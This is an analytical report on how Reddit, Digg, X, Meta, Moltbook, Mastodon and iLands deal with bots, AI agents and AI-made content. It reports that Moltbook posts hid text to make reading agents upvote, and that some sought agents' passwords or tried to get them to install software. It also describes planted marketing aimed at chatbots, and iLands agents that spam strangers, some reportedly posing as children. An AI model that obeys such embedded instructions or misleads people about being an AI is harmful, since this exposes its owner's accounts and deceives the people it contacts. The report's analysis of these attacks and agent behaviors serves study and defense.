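Much of the abuse reported since March comes from marketing. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reported in July that brands were planting disguised advertising on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT would repeat it, and that Reddit had responded with its own AI tools. Because OpenAI and Google both have deals to use Reddit's content, a planted recommendation can reach people who never visit the site.

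Human checks are poorly suited to stopping the sale of upvotes. Novaknown found a seller advertising upvotes at 2 cents each from accounts more than six months old, delivered at 50 an hour so that the rise looks natural. If the seller's claim of "real accounts" is true, their owners could pass any check that only tests whether a user is human, even though the votes they sell are manipulation.

In October, Reddit said that it would require visitors to log in to browse, partly to curb scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Programs that only read pages, which Wikipedia's approval process does not cover, would then need an account that Reddit could suspend. Other visitors would also no longer be able to read anonymously.

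There is no public count of people Reddit has wrongly flagged since March. PPC Land reports fears rather than documented cases. One user said Instagram had once mistaken her for a bot and that she couldn't get her account back even with videos of herself. Others worried that people would report accounts with unpopular views to trigger checks on them. Huffman's post did not describe any safeguard against this.

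Even a low error rate could affect many people. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. If its signals wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 121,000 people would have to prove they were human. Most could do so in seconds with a passkey. Those who lack a suitable device, or who refuse on principle, could lose part of their access without breaking any rule.

### A person, not a name

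Many users objected to the checks on privacy grounds, and some said they would leave if Reddit ever required ID. Anonymity matters on a site where people discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages. Huffman replied that Reddit wants to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". It prefers outside services that would neither give Reddit the user's real identity nor learn the user's Reddit name or activity. Where the law requires government ID, Reddit says it never sees the document.

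This is a good answer to the fear that Reddit will compile a list of users' names. It is less reassuring about the outside companies, because they still have to examine the user's face or document, and users have to trust that the separation works as described.

Privacy also limits what the check can prove. A passkey reveals almost nothing about its owner, so it cannot show that 13 accounts belong to 13 people. Stronger evidence would require asking people for more, such as a biometric scan. Reddit has started with the mildest check and limited it to suspicious accounts, which is reasonable if the main aim is to stop cheap automation, but the check would not have stopped the Zurich team.

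### Digg's shutdown

Digg, a site where users submit links and vote on them, reopened to the public in January 2026 after a long absence and closed again on 13 March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" wave of bots. According to the shutdown letter quoted by 9to5Mac, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and automated accounts arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, as Chowdhry reports in *Digg*, but could not restore trust in its votes.

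Digg also attributed its failure to not finding the right "product-market fit", as Daily Dot reports, and to underestimating how loyal people were to the communities they already used. Digg is the only source for how bad the bots were, and a failing company has some reason to emphasise an outside problem. The case is decent evidence that bots can badly damage a voting site, but it cannot show that Digg would have survived without them.

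A small site is more exposed to fake votes than a large one. Fifty bot votes would put a link at the top of a new site where popular links get 20 real votes, but would hardly matter on an established forum where popular links get 2,000. A new site also has few regular members who might notice something wrong. Digg promised to rebuild with a "completely reimagined angle of attack", according to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down*.

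## X, Instagram and Facebook: detection and reduced reach

Volunteers approve each agent on Wikipedia, but the largest social networks have far too many accounts for that. X (formerly Twitter) and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, enforce their disclosure rules mainly with software that looks for signs of automation or AI-made content. X removes many of the accounts it catches. Meta mostly leaves undisclosed AI content up but stops recommending it to people who don't follow the account that posted it.

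### X's rules for automated accounts

X's *Developer Guidelines* require the operator of an automated account to turn on an "Automated" label, say in the bio who runs the account, and link the account to one that a person manages. The label appears on the profile and sometimes on posts, according to X's *About automated account labels*.

A label does not entitle the account to do everything a person can do. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, set these limits:

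- The account may post news, weather or entertainment automatically, but not about trending topics.
- It may reply only to people who have shown that they want contact, for instance by replying to one of its posts. It gets one reply per interaction and must stop when asked.
- It may not like posts automatically.
- Its operator may not run several accounts for much the same purpose.
- If AI writes its replies, the operator needs X's written approval first.

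X may respond to a breach by hiding posts from search or suspending the account.

On 23 February 2026, X also built part of the reply rule into its API. Cubbins (2026) reports that a program can reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted its account. X therefore doesn't have to judge whether each reply is spam. Enterprise customers and public utility apps are exempt, and ordinary automated posts are unaffected.

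On X, as on Reddit, a program can bypass the API by using an ordinary browser. X permanently suspends accounts that it detects doing this.

### The July campaign against chatbot replies

In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company had found and removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Most posted generic commentary about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotions from AI companies, according to Bier's posts in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

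The sweep was small compared with the removals X had reported in April. According to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), Bier said that X was then suspending 208 bots a minute. At that rate, X would remove 42,000 in under three and a half hours. Both figures come from X, and like Reddit's daily count, they do not show how many accounts were missed.

Bier also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months because X kept blocking them. According to Bier, X now responds to a new method within 12 to 18 hours. If each of the 40 methods had worked for that long, the spammer would have posted successfully for 20 to 30 days of those six months. Faster detection can therefore greatly reduce a persistent spammer's output without ending it.

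Detection also catches people who have done nothing wrong. Search Engine Journal quotes an X user whose account was flagged as spam and reinstated about 12 hours after they requested a review. In March, a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for roughly 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Other users complained that X had rejected their appeals instantly.

### Chat bots, liveness checks and AI labels on X

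In August, X launched an interface that lets businesses run bots in its private messaging service. Its uses include bookings, order queries and service updates (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*).

These accounts come with a label, "Automated by @owner", which links to the owner's account. Under X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*, the bots can read public posts and send private messages but cannot publish posts. Each project gets one bot by default, and the number allowed depends on its payment plan. The built-in label is more reliable disclosure than one the operator has to switch on, but it only covers operators who choose this interface.

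In October, X added a liveness check for accounts that haven't declared themselves. If X detects activity that suggests a bot, it asks the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let users pass by waving a hand at the camera. Hutchinson mentions no specific penalty for failing, though X's general rules allow it to suspend accounts for prohibited automation.

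Like Reddit's passkeys, Face ID cannot show that each account has a different owner. X could detect an operator with many accounts by comparing faces in selfie videos, but it would have to collect more sensitive data about everyone it checks.

In November, X showed examples of a label it was testing for individual posts. The label appears when X's software detects signs of AI in a post, and it explains why the post was flagged. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that authors will be able to dispute a label and that X can use their feedback to train its detector. Some of that feedback will be unreliable, because spammers have an incentive to dispute correct labels.

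### What Meta requires people to label

Meta has had trouble defining what counts as AI content. In May 2024 it began using a "Made with AI" label, which also appeared on content with only minor AI edits. It then changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

In 2026, Instagram added an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts, as MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* describes. Many of the accounts that most needed the label had a reason not to use it. Indicator examined half a dozen AI-generated influencers with about a million followers in total and found that most did not disclose that they were AI-generated. All but one had a profile on Fanvue, where people can pay for explicit photos. Indicator chose this small group because they posted fake photos with celebrities,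 so the findings do not show how common concealment is.

On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would reduce the reach of accounts that should have it but don't. *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the rule covers accounts featuring AI-generated people. It applies if the person shown "was generated or substantially created with AI" (Instagram, quoted by Net Influencer). Instagram notifies accounts it detects and may stop recommending them in places such as Reels and Explore. Accounts that add the label themselves keep their normal distribution.

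TechSpot points out that the August rule does not apply to accounts that post AI-made content all day but do not feature an AI-generated person. On 2 December, Meta extended the penalty to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook, which covers some of that content.

The December rule requires a label on posts containing a photorealistic image, realistic video or realistic-sounding audio made with AI that people could reasonably mistake for the real thing. The requirement is new for still images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Meta had said on an earlier help page that images did not need a label.

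When Meta detects a missing label, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post, which may then reach only the account's followers. The creator can add the label or request a review. Creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or Page, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook also introduced an "AI-generated Page" label and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person but lack the label.

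The rule exempts cartoons, other clearly stylised work and minor edits. Lacsina's *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* explains that Meta will not remove a post simply because AI made it. The rule also leaves out text, so an agent could write comments on Facebook without needing this label. That is a large gap for communities where agents take part mainly by writing.

### Labels on accounts and labels on content

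Labels on accounts and labels on content give readers different information, and even two account labels can mean different things.

| Label | Attached to | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Automated" (X) | Account | Software runs the account, and who manages it | Whether AI writes its posts |
| AI label in testing (X) | Post | AI may have helped make the post | Whether an agent posted it |
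| "AI-generated profile" (Instagram) or "AI-generated Page" (Facebook) | Account | The person shown is AI-generated | Whether software runs the account |
| AI label on media (Instagram and Facebook) | Image, video or audio | AI made or edited it | Whether the account is automated |

A person who runs an AI influencer by hand needs Instagram's profile label but would not need X's "Automated" label. The reverse is true for an agent that posts real landscape photographs. Neither label counts as intent disclosure.

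### When does disclosing pay?

Meta can only demote the unlabelled posts it detects. A creator who cares only about reach will therefore weigh the views they would lose by labelling a post against the risk of being caught if they don't.

Suppose a realistic AI-made video gets 10,000 views if it has no label and Meta doesn't notice. If Meta detects it, the video reaches only followers and gets 2,000 views. With a label it gets 8,000, because some viewers scroll past content they know is AI-made. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected number of views without a label is:

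10,000 × (1 − *p*) + 2,000 × *p* = 10,000 − 8,000*p*

Labelling a video brings more views when an unlabelled one would average fewer than 8,000, which happens when the detection rate *p* is above 25%. An unlabelled video would average 9,200 views at a detection rate of 10%, more than if it were labelled, but only 6,800 at 40%.

The result depends heavily on how many views the label costs:

| Views with a label | Detection rate above which disclosing pays |
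|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% |
| 8,000 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 62.5% |
| 2,000 | Disclosing never pays |

The rule therefore depends on Meta's promise not to demote labelled posts. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that Instagram says a label will not in itself reduce a post's visibility. But Meta cannot promise that viewers will be just as interested in labelled videos, which will still get fewer views if people skip them.

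Meta also makes it easy to recover from being caught, which is fair to people who forgot the label but weakens the deterrent. Suppose a creator adds the label after Meta detects the video, and the video ends up with 6,000 views instead of 2,000. Disclosing from the start would then get more views on average only if the detection rate were above 50%. The restrictions on repeat offenders strengthen the deterrent, because a creator who is caught often enough could lose recommendations for every post.

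Instagram may warn creators before they publish if a file contains signals that AI made it. This is useful to honest creators, but it could also help others avoid disclosure by labeling only the posts that trigger a warning. Meta might still detect the unlabeled posts later.

The detection rate that matters is the individual creator's, which may be far from the average. Sunnetci reports that Instagram relies partly on technical signals embedded in media files and acknowledges that it cannot detect every AI-made post. A creator who uploads a file straight from an AI tool may face a high risk of detection, while one who strips out the signals may face very little. The rule is therefore likely to work best on creators who make little effort to hide their use of AI.

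Reach is also a poor measure of what some creators could lose by disclosing. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram "AI creator" label* argues that they could lose revenue or their followers' trust. In the example, suppose each view earns 2 cents when viewers think the person is real and 1 cent when they know she isn't. A labelled video would earn $80, an undetected one $200 and a demoted one $40. The detection rate above which disclosing is the better choice would then rise from 25% to 75%.

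If even a demoted account kept some value, the threat of demotion would not give the battery company enough reason to label its 30 fake customers, even if the platform detected every one. Demotion could still shrink the fake customers' audience, but only for the accounts the platform found.

Meta's detection rate is unknown, and the December rule is only days old. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that enforcement will be effective and points out that Meta has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. This evidence is indirect, because deciding whether to remove a video is different from detecting a missing label, but it is a good reason not to assume a high detection rate.

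### Automation that the platforms promote

X and Meta also have a commercial interest in the automation they police. X sells access to its API and exempts Enterprise customers from the February limit on replies. Bier said in July that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" runs counter to X's mission, yet X allows approved AI reply bots and promotes them as a way to increase engagement. Some of the spammers used Grok, the AI model that X offers its users, until X blocked the method.

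X's own bot accounts, launched in August, cannot publish posts, so Hutchinson's suggestion that the launch may have made the bot problem worse is doubtful for public conversations. The bots could still send unwanted private messages, which X's rules prohibit.

Meta has built its chatbot into Instagram and Facebook, and it bought Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. It also offers advertisers tools that generate images. According to Social Media Today, Meta automatically labels images and videos that advertisers create or significantly edit with its tools. It doesn't need to detect this content because it knows when its own tools were used. When advertisers use other companies' tools, Meta has to look for metadata that the advertiser may have removed.

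## Moltbook: rate limits and filters on a network made of agents

Only AI agents may post, comment and vote on Moltbook, though people may watch. X and Meta, by contrast, have to guess which of their accounts are automated. Moltbook copies Reddit's topic communities, votes and karma, so it shows what rate limits, filters and votes do when agents hold all the accounts.

Moltbook launched in late January 2026 and was briefly famous for posts in which agents seemed to debate their own consciousness. Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the team's approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory".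 Existing users could still use the site, though the newsletter FutureParty expected that to be temporary.

The site was still taking new agents that spring, when Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 of their own on it for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). They put its size at more than 200,000 verified agents, 2 million posts and 15 million comments. The latest large count, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October), covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. These totals are cumulative, so they don't show how busy the site is now.

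### How an agent joins and what it is told to do

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the site's rules. It uses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March, and traces much of the agents' behavior to three text files on Moltbook's server.

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on the agent owner's computer. An agent joins by following a public instruction file, skill.md, and its owner confirms the new account by email and with a post on X. From then on, the agent downloads heartbeat.md every 30 minutes and works through it as a checklist. Another file, rules.md, sets limits on what agents may do.

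Moltbook can therefore change its members' routine by editing a file, which no site for people can do. The agents' owners share that power, since they write each agent's personality file, SOUL.md, and can tell the agent directly what to post.

A linked X account is weak evidence of who controls an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 106,916 linked X accounts had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and the typical one had no followers. The battery company from the earlier example could have made a blank X account for each of its 30 agents, and each account would have counted as a separate owner.

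That count also omits agents without a linked X account, which is a bigger gap. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found the database open to anyone in the site's first days. Moltbook then advertised 1.5 million agents, which belonged to about 17,000 owners, or roughly 88 agents each.

### Three floods in ten days

In one minute on 31 January, a single account made 4,999 posts inviting other agents to trade votes, according to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026). The token bucket described earlier, which allows five actions at once and then one every 20 seconds, would have let eight of them through. The same account and a related one ran a second campaign that day, hiding text in their posts to try to make any agent reading them upvote and follow.

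The next flood came from four accounts, which Li found had written 131,399 comments, almost all of them on 5 February. That was 32% of all the comments collected up to then. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li takes as a sign that one operator ran all four. Their comments were more varied than an ordinary agent's, so a filter for repeated text would have been of little use.

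Cryptocurrency spam followed on 9 February, most of it short automated messages for creating tokens. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) copied the site's posts that day and again a week later for *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*. By the second copy, Moltbook had deleted 57,093 of the posts in the first, including 89% of those from 9 February. About 87% of the deleted posts contained typical spam keywords.

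Counts of the wave differ widely. The first copy held 57,113 posts from 9 February, while Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) report 371,085 for the same day in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* and believe that even their collection was far from complete.

The clean-up worked in the narrow sense. Among posts from 7 to 9 February, it cut the share of spam from 62.6% to 1.0%. Comments did not recover, though, as the figures from Chen and colleagues show:

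| Posts from | Mean comments per post | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 6 February | 31.7 | 4 |
| 7 to 9 February | 8.3 | 4 |
| 10 to 16 February | 1.7 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that removing spam does not by itself bring back conversation, and suspect that the novelty had worn off. They treat the early activity as organic because few of the first posts were spam. But they filtered spam only from posts, not from comments, so the early mean of 31.7 comments per post includes the flood of 5 February, and part of the later drop was a loss of fake conversation. The median is a better guide, and it still shows a real decline, from four comments per post to none.

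### Six rule changes

Moltbook was rewriting its rules throughout this period. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the three files and found six changes. For each change, they compared the seven days before it with the seven days after (four days for the last change). The right-hand column lists other events that could have affected the result.

| Date | Change | Before and after | What else was happening |
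|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | The site was offline for about 44 hours |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% | Comment flood the same day |
| 8 February | In its first 24 hours, an agent may make 3 posts and 20 comments and join 1 new community | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 | Spam wave; comments collapsed across the site |
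| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day; their share fell 4.8 points, from 40.5% to 35.7% | All posting there fell sharply |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public | Posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; spam share rose from 8.3% to 15.6% | Looser rules on following other agents |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist, with advice not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | Posting had just surged |

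The paper concludes that hard constraints, such as rate limits and content filters, almost immediately change what agents do. Agents ignore soft guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

The percentages are weaker evidence of the rules' effects than they appear. Moltbook applied each new rule to everyone at once, so there was no control group. Several changes also came three to six days apart, so a seven-day window for one often includes another.

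### Did the limits limit anything?

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents masked the effect of the comment limit of 31 January. The flood on 5 February suggests a simpler explanation, that the limit did not hold. Under the limit, the four accounts could have posted at most 400 comments between them that day, but they posted more than 118,000. Either Moltbook's server was not enforcing the limit or these accounts had found a way around it, so stating the limit in the instruction file was not enough to stop an operator who chose to ignore it.

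The cap on new agents has the most impressive result, an 88% drop, but its details don't fit the explanation well. Under the new rule, newcomers averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, so some must have exceeded the cap of three. One possible reason is that some agents registered but waited a day to start posting, when the cap no longer applied.

Almost all of the drop was in comments. Subtracting posts from total actions leaves about 29 comments per newcomer in the week before the cap and about 0.4 in the week after, far below the 20 that the cap allowed. A cap of 20 could cause such a fall if a few newcomers had been writing nearly all the comments, which is possible on a site this unequal. But older agents, which the cap did not cover, stopped commenting at about the same time. Comments across the whole site fell from 2.2 million on its busiest day, between 4 and 6 February, to fewer than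 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. Newcomers would probably have commented much less that week even without the cap.

The same problem affects the cryptocurrency rule. If crypto posts made up 40.5% of posts in the main community before the rule and 35.7% after, then other posts there must have fallen by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500. If crypto posts had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of the actual 4,167. By this rough estimate, around 95% of the 83% drop in crypto posts was part of a general fall in posting.

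The rule may still have worked slowly, because the crypto share had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, but it then rose again to 53.1%. Over a longer period, Gautam and colleagues classed 64% of 2.6 million posts up to mid-April as crypto-related, using broad keyword patterns that probably also catch some unrelated posts.

### A puzzle that agents can solve

Moltbook's puzzle has to let software in, unlike the puzzles many sites use to block it, and a spammer's agent can do the arithmetic as well as any other agent. 10a Labs also note that a person can pass the check by hand or with a language model, then post in bulk through an agent's account.

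It is therefore no surprise that the puzzle failed to stop spam, but the figures don't show that it made spam worse. On the same day, Moltbook stopped advising agents to be very selective about following others and adopted much more permissive wording. Zerhoudi and colleagues think this widened the reach of marginal posts. The redesign then arrived before the seven days were up, and the data don't separate the effects of these changes.

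It is also unclear when the check began. In the week before 25 February, 60% of posts already had "verified" status, and 10a Labs date the check to early February. The comparison may therefore be between two versions of a puzzle rather than between a puzzle and no puzzle.

The puzzle may have helped more than the totals suggest. Before the change, about 7,300 of 12,176 daily posts (60.3%) were verified. Afterwards, about 8,700 of 31,629 (27.6%) were verified, and about two-thirds were stuck as "pending". Verified posts rose by only 19%, while total posts rose by 160%. If pending posts were hidden, most of the increase never reached the feed. The spam share appears to cover both hidden and visible posts, so it doesn't show how much spam agents actually saw.

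### When a written rule works

The redesign around 1 March provides the best evidence of an effect on posting volume, because Zerhoudi and colleagues identified a sentence in it that told agents not to post merely because it had been a while. But they had only four days of data afterwards, and they estimated the date of the redesign from a copy archived on 5 March. Part of the fall in posting was probably the end of a surge, and the new rate of 17,616 posts a day was still well above late February's 12,176.

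The redesign and the cryptocurrency rule were written instructions, not limits in the earlier sense of a server refusing an action. The authors count both among their hard constraints, but an agent could disregard either one, just as it could disregard advice to upvote good posts. If these rules did change behaviour, that is evidence that soft guidance can work.

The other half of the conclusion, that guidance works once it becomes a step in the checklist, is also doubtful. The redesign made replying to activity on an agent's own posts its top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the change may need more time, but an agent that checks in every 30 minutes would have run the new list 192 times in those four days. The redesign also told agents to upvote everything they genuinely enjoyed, and the share of comments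 with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

An experiment with a control gives better evidence on written guidance. Wilson and colleagues ran their 13 agents on the live site for a week, giving each about 400 sessions and the same checklist. Four of the agents differed from the control agent only in the personality file, and the prompt that started each session included an instruction to follow it. One, with instructions to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment. Another, written as an eager explainer, averaged 261, and the control averaged 92. An agent written to be contrary used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the control.

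The experiment had only one agent for each personality, so small differences could be chance, but a gap of 28 to 1 is hard to explain that way. Agents can clearly follow loosely worded guidance when someone tells them to consult it. In this experiment the guidance came from the owner, which is a little worrying for moderation, because a site may ask agents to be civil or brief when their owners have asked for the opposite.

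Examples may influence agents more than advice does. Every sample post in Moltbook's files went to the community called "general" until the redesign, and probably after it. That community received 63% of all posts, although Moltbook had 5,400 communities. Much of this was spam, so the example was not the only cause.

Moltbook could have tested its rules properly with little effort. Agents fetch the files from its server, so it could have given a new version to a random half of the agents and compared the two halves. The comparison would have been imperfect because agents in one half read and answer those in the other, but it would have removed the effect of a spam wave or a quiet week.

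### How much of this did people steer?

A rule for agents may fail because a person is posting. Li tried to estimate how often that happened from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person posts whenever that person chooses. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap.

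If an agent's last four gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.18. With gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4 but the coefficient is 1.3. Li classifies agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

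It is easy to read too much into these figures, because software can be irregular too. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 busiest agents that were still active in March and found 99 of them irregular. Many posted in bursts less than a second apart, which no person could do by hand.

Moltbook cut the check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data, which would also have distorted the test. An agent that posted on schedule at every check, with 20 gaps of four hours followed by 40 gaps of 30 minutes, would have a coefficient of 0.99, on the edge of the human-influenced group.

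Li's second line of evidence comes from the 44-hour shutdown. When the site came back on 3 February, every agent needed new login credentials, and 88% of those that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 37% overall. That fits the idea that attentive owners returned first. But elsewhere Li explains a rise in regular agents after the restart by saying that they needed no manual reconfiguration, and the two accounts can't both be right.

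People probably steered much of the activity, but nobody knows the exact share. Li studied six viral themes, including talk of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with an account that the test marks as clearly autonomous. In the first days, the open database also let anyone post as any agent. The Associated Press reports that Moltbook has since fixed this.

### Why downvotes and karma failed

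Reddit relies on its members to downvote bad posts. Moltbook copied Reddit's voting buttons, but its agents rarely downvoted. In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts received 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so about 0.6% of votes were downvotes, whereas the share on Reddit is typically 10% to 20%. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes, and 97.3% of them had no upvotes.

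The checklist is part of the reason. It prompted agents to comment and post, but until March it had no step for voting, which was only advised in another file. As a result, posts could collect many comments but few votes. One post had a reported 99,463 comments and two upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues also found that, unlike in human communities, upvotes did not grow in proportion to the size of a discussion.

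Developers train language models to be agreeable, which probably also makes agents less likely to downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and found open conflict in only 0.01% of the replies they examined, while 65% had no argumentative connection to the earlier message. The classifier may mislabel agents' writing, but agents that seldom disagree are unlikely to be good moderators. The March redesign encouraged more upvotes, which do not push bad posts down.

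Some agents objected to what they saw. Chen and colleagues describe a post complaining that Moltbook was broken and rewarded "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". It drew 728 upvotes and 4,440 comments. Agents also coined a mocking name for generic posts. This criticism took the form of more posts and upvotes, so it added to the feed without removing anything from it.

Karma was an even worse guide. The agent with the most had about 235,000 points and four posts. The most upvoted post on the site had 7,858 upvotes, so four posts as popular as that would have earned only about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone assigned the points outside the voting system. Whatever the source, an agent that trusted high-karma accounts would have been relying on a number that had little to do with what those accounts wrote.

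The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material also received far more upvotes (80,291) than downvotes (218). They produced about a fifth of all such material in the sample, so a person reviewing only those accounts could have done more to curb it than thousands of agents could by downvoting.

When downvotes are rare, anyone who can organise upvotes can influence a ranking. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for posts on which several agents had acted within minutes of each other. These posts had about six times as much early interaction as similar posts and appeared in the feed more than three times as much. That doesn't prove that coordination made them visible, because a post that is popular for other reasons will also attract several agents at once.

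Political propaganda was visible on Moltbook, but this did not lead to much copying. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) examined 673,127 posts and found that 1% were political propaganda. Fifty agents wrote 49% of those posts. The propaganda drew slightly more comments than other posts, but 69% of the comments were neither political nor propaganda. Agents that reply without engaging are poor conversation partners, but they may also be less likely to spread opinions. The study counted comments and did not trace votes or later posts, so the propaganda could have spread in other ways.

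### Posts aimed at the agents that read them

Estimates of harmful content on Moltbook differ. 10a Labs classified 18.3% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, while Zerhoudi and colleagues estimated 27.6% for a larger sample that included comments. Both used automated classifiers, and 10a Labs warns that its "manipulative" category, by far the largest of the three, probably overcounts.

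In the 10a Labs count, the classifier marked 1.48% of posts as malicious, the smallest and most serious category. It is also the best checked, because a security specialist reviewed these posts. They included scams, attempts to obtain agents' passwords and attempts to get agents to install untrusted software. Many appeared in ordinary discussions about how to run an agent, where a reader would expect technical advice.

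People can fall for such posts too, but an agent may treat what it reads as an instruction and may have access to its owner's files and accounts. 10a Labs measured how many of these posts there were but not how often agents obeyed them, so the damage is unknown.

A rate limit offers little protection because a single post can be enough to do harm. Downvotes would come too late even if agents cast them, since some agents must read a post before any can vote on it. Deletion has the same weakness, because half of the posts that received comments got their first within 55 seconds. To protect the first reader, Moltbook would have to check posts before showing them. The puzzle it introduced tests whether the author can do arithmetic and does not check what the post contains.

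## iLands and Mastodon: agents arriving in communities run by volunteers

Moltbook's agents mostly stayed on their own site. In late summer 2026, agents and other automated accounts began appearing uninvited elsewhere. Agents from a network called iLands emailed strangers to ask for work. Around the same time, automated sign-ups overwhelmed small servers running Mastodon, free software for building a social network out of many independent sites. Nobody has shown that the two are connected, but in both cases unpaid people did most of the work of dealing with them.

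### Agents that have to earn their keep

iLands describes itself as a network where people and user-made agents "create, earn, socialize, refuse, and shape a society together". A user sets up an agent with a character and a lasting memory, and the agent then publishes work, talks to other agents and looks for jobs. Running it uses up tokens, which here are a kind of currency. About 1,000 tokens equal one dollar, as Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, reports.

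The founder, Kaixin Tang, has written on X that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and that the average agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents. At that rate, the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. An agent that runs out goes dormant but can recover.

A single $25 job would buy enough tokens to keep an average agent running for 109 days, which makes cold emails attractive even if hardly anyone replies. If each email costs the agent 10 tokens, or one cent, one job would pay for 2,500 emails. If each recipient spent 20 seconds on theirs, the emails would take up about 14 hours of other people's time.

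iLands had 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026, according to the company, including some in a low-power mode. Tang's earlier post put the number at just over 27,000. The company also counted 5,210 agents that had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X at least once. Neither of the company's figures covers email.

### The September emails

Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received more than a dozen of these emails in three days, most offering research for about $25. As a freelancer, he needed work too. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes one in which an agent called Leo Ashford corrected a myth on the newsletter's error page and then offered its services.

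*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 emails from AI agents in a week. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research, and most asked for money. Other agents offered to fact-check an article for $20 or to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is.

The emails that recipients published generally disclosed that an AI had written them. Leo Ashford's pitch included the words "I'm an AI agent". Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reproduces an email from an agent called Christopher, which disclosed this in the text and again in a footer. These examples can't show that every iLands email was as open, because recipients might not realise that an AI had written an email that didn't say so. Codega cites a report in Futurism that some agents pretended to be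 children.

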